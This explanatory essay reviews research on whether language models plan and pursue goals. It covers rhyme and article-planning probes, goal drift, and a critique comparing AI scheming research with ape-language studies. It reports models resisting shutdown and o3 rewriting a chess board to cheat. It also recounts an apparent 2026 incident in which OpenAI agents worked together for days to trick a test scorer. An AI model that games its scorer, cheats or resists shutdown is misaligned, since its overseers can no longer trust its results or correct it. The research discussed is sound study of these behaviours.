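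Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that being able to predict a future word from a network's activity doesn't show that the network plans. A probe could probably predict the later outputs of a program that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, but the program has no need to plan. They count a model as planning only if it has an internal representation that causes it to write a certain word later and to prepare for that word.

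One task in a study of Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights was to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The model should write "an" because the word after it will be "accountant". Only the largest model reliably chose "an" when it was needed. Suppressing the features for the planned word made this model worse at choosing "an", and strengthening them made smaller models better at it.

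The same models did much less planning in couplets. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the features for a rhyme at the end of the first line, the larger models produced a new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. But the words before the new rhyme didn't lead into it any better than the original words had. The models often had a rhyme ready early but mostly didn't build the line towards it.

Models also differ from one another. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that altering activity at the line break could change the rhyme in Gemma 2 9B but not in Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size.

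Training may explain why planning is so patchy. While a model is learning to predict text, it receives the correct next word even after a wrong guess. If it predicts "a" where the text has "an", it continues from "an" rather than from its own mistake. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning on text a model has written itself encourages planning more, because the model then has to continue from its earlier choices. Planning also increased with model size in their experiments, so the results are a poor guide to larger models.

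### Does the model use what it can do?

A language model can fail at a task because it lacks the ability or doesn't use it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt et al., 2025) therefore defines goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses its abilities for a goal, and measures it separately from those abilities.

Everitt and colleagues tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on four main tasks and found that most were not fully goal-directed, meaning that they did not make full use of their abilities to complete the task. Suppose a task has three steps, and a model gets each one right 90 per cent of the time when tested on that step alone. If it used these abilities fully, it should complete the whole task about 73 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729). If it completes the task only 40 per cent of the time, a lack of ability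 at the individual steps does not fully explain its failures.

This is a useful measure of how well a model pursues a goal it was given. It doesn't show whether the model has an intention, because a system with only learned responses could get a perfect score if the responses suited the task. A low score doesn't show that a system has no goals either, since the system may have a different goal. For example, a student who could pass an exam may not revise because they want to do something else.

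*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines tests of an agent's behaviour with probes of its model's internal activity. The agent performed well when its surroundings changed without making the task harder, and when it had to achieve one goal to reach another. But it was also sensitive to goal-like cues that were irrelevant to its task. These cues may have triggered a learned response, or the agent may have mistaken them for its goal.

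### Taking away the reason to act

Outcome devaluation could help to separate these explanations. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, designed a version for language-model agents but haven't run it. Two identical copies of an agent would learn to earn rewards by responding to cues, one with brief training and the other with much more. The researchers would then make an outcome worthless, either by changing its reward in a separate phase or by telling the copies that it no longer has value, and test both without feedback.

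Researchers would also test whether the agent knows which response earns which outcome, and try silencing the pathway that links cues directly to responses. It would be good evidence of a habit if the agent knows what its response earns, keeps responding after long training but not after brief training, and stops when they silence this pathway. Unlike many experiments on rats and people, this test would not depend on a failure to find a difference. But researchers can use it only if they can tell the agent's habits apart from its goal-directed processes.

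Language models, unlike rats, are trained on text about habits, so a model might keep responding after long training because people in that text do so. Schulz and Scheuber would therefore give a written description of the training to a copy of the model that hasn't had it. If the copy behaved in the same way, the description alone could account for the result. They reviewed 43 studies that described machines in psychiatric terms or produced similar states in them. None of the studies of machines trained on text included a test that ruled out this kind of explanation.

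In the closest experiments so far, an agent's goal changes partway through a task. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents received instructions to minimise emissions and later to maximise profit. Most of the models had trouble sticking to the right goal. The newer ones consistently recognised the change but often failed to pursue the new goal. In a 32-step version, only GPT-5.1 consistently switched completely within ten steps.

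An agent that knows it has a new goal but keeps acting on the old one resembles Adams's heavily trained rats, though these agents were following instructions and received no training between the two phases. They may have been continuing the pattern in the record of their earlier actions, or they may just have been bad at making a profit.

An earlier study, *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), found a different pattern. The longer agents spent on the first goal, the more they drifted from the second, and the more their stated goal drifted too. They usually described a mixture of the two goals. This seems more like a mistake about what they were supposed to do than a habit, so an intentional explanation fits fairly well. But a model's description of its goal may not match what controls its actions.

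### Lessons from a chimpanzee

Some researchers claim that AI systems already scheme, meaning that they covertly pursue goals people don't want them to have. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares the research behind this claim with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

Washoe, a chimpanzee, learned 132 signs, and when she first saw a swan she signed "water bird". Stories like this convinced many researchers that apes could form sentences. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded his own chimpanzee, Nim, and analysed everything Nim signed. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. One of Nim's "sentences" had sixteen signs, but it was just a repeated demand for an orange. Terrace suggested that the apes had learned that signing a lot would bring a treat sooner.

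Summerfield and colleagues think that research on AI scheming often relies on striking anecdotes, and lacks control conditions and a clear theory of what would count as scheming. They also object to describing models as "pretending" or "willing" to do harm when the results have a simpler explanation.

In one study that Summerfield and colleagues discuss, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, and it did. The researchers warned that models might hide their abilities, but the model may just have been following instructions. In other studies, a model must complete a set of problems but is also told to shut down. Summerfield and colleagues suggest comparing this with a harmless conflict, in which a model must recommend one dessert but learns that another is better. If it wavers just as much, its refusal to shut down isn't good evidence that it wants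 to survive.

Summerfield and colleagues accept that OpenAI's o3 cheated at chess, since it tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74 per cent of games. But the researchers who tested it also counted unexpected moves as cheating, and these could simply have been bad moves. Summerfield and colleagues think that AI systems may come to scheme, and that this is a reason to demand better evidence.

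This is good advice, but a simpler explanation of this sort can still involve a goal. Terrace denied that Nim was forming sentences, but not that he wanted the orange. If Nim signed because he had learned that signing brought oranges, his signing may have been goal-directed. Similarly, a model that gives wrong answers because someone told it to may still plan how to do so. Better controls can show whether a goal came from the instructions, which matters a great deal for safety, but they can't by themselves show that the model had no goal.

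Summerfield and colleagues also compare a language model to an actor playing a gangster, whose performance reveals little about what he wants or how he behaves off stage. Researchers who study scheming could reply that an AI agent with access to real computers can do real harm while playing a part. They could also say that one clear case shows that a behaviour is possible, even if it does not show how common the behaviour is. That is a fair defence of single cases, provided the researchers have ruled out simpler explanations.

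### Two explanations of one attack

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face while taking a cybersecurity test. Greenblatt (2026) investigated the attack with two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In his summary of their findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, he says that the agents worked together for days to trick the test's scorer into accepting cheats. A technical report by OpenAI discusses reward hacking, which is getting a reward in a way the designers didn't intend.

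Greenblatt explains the behaviour by what the agents intended, while calling it reward hacking explains it by what their training had rewarded. Huckins (2026) writes in *The Inside Story on Why OpenAI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report found the company had inadvertently trained the models to cheat. Both explanations can be true, because rewards for cheating could have given the agents the goal of getting past the scorer. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to ask both how an agent's reasoning developed and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour.

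Intention and learned response would be competing explanations if training had left the agents with a habit of cheating that they followed whether or not it served a goal. Researchers could test this with copies of the agents in a sealed simulation. They could tell some copies that the score no longer mattered, check that they understood this, and give them no feedback. If these copies stopped cheating while the others continued, they had probably been cheating for the score. If they kept cheating, they might be acting out of habit, but they might also have disbelieved what they were told or had some other goal.

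The result would help developers decide how to stop the cheating. If a particular opportunity triggers it, removing that opportunity may be enough, but an agent pursuing a high score is likely to look for another way to get it.
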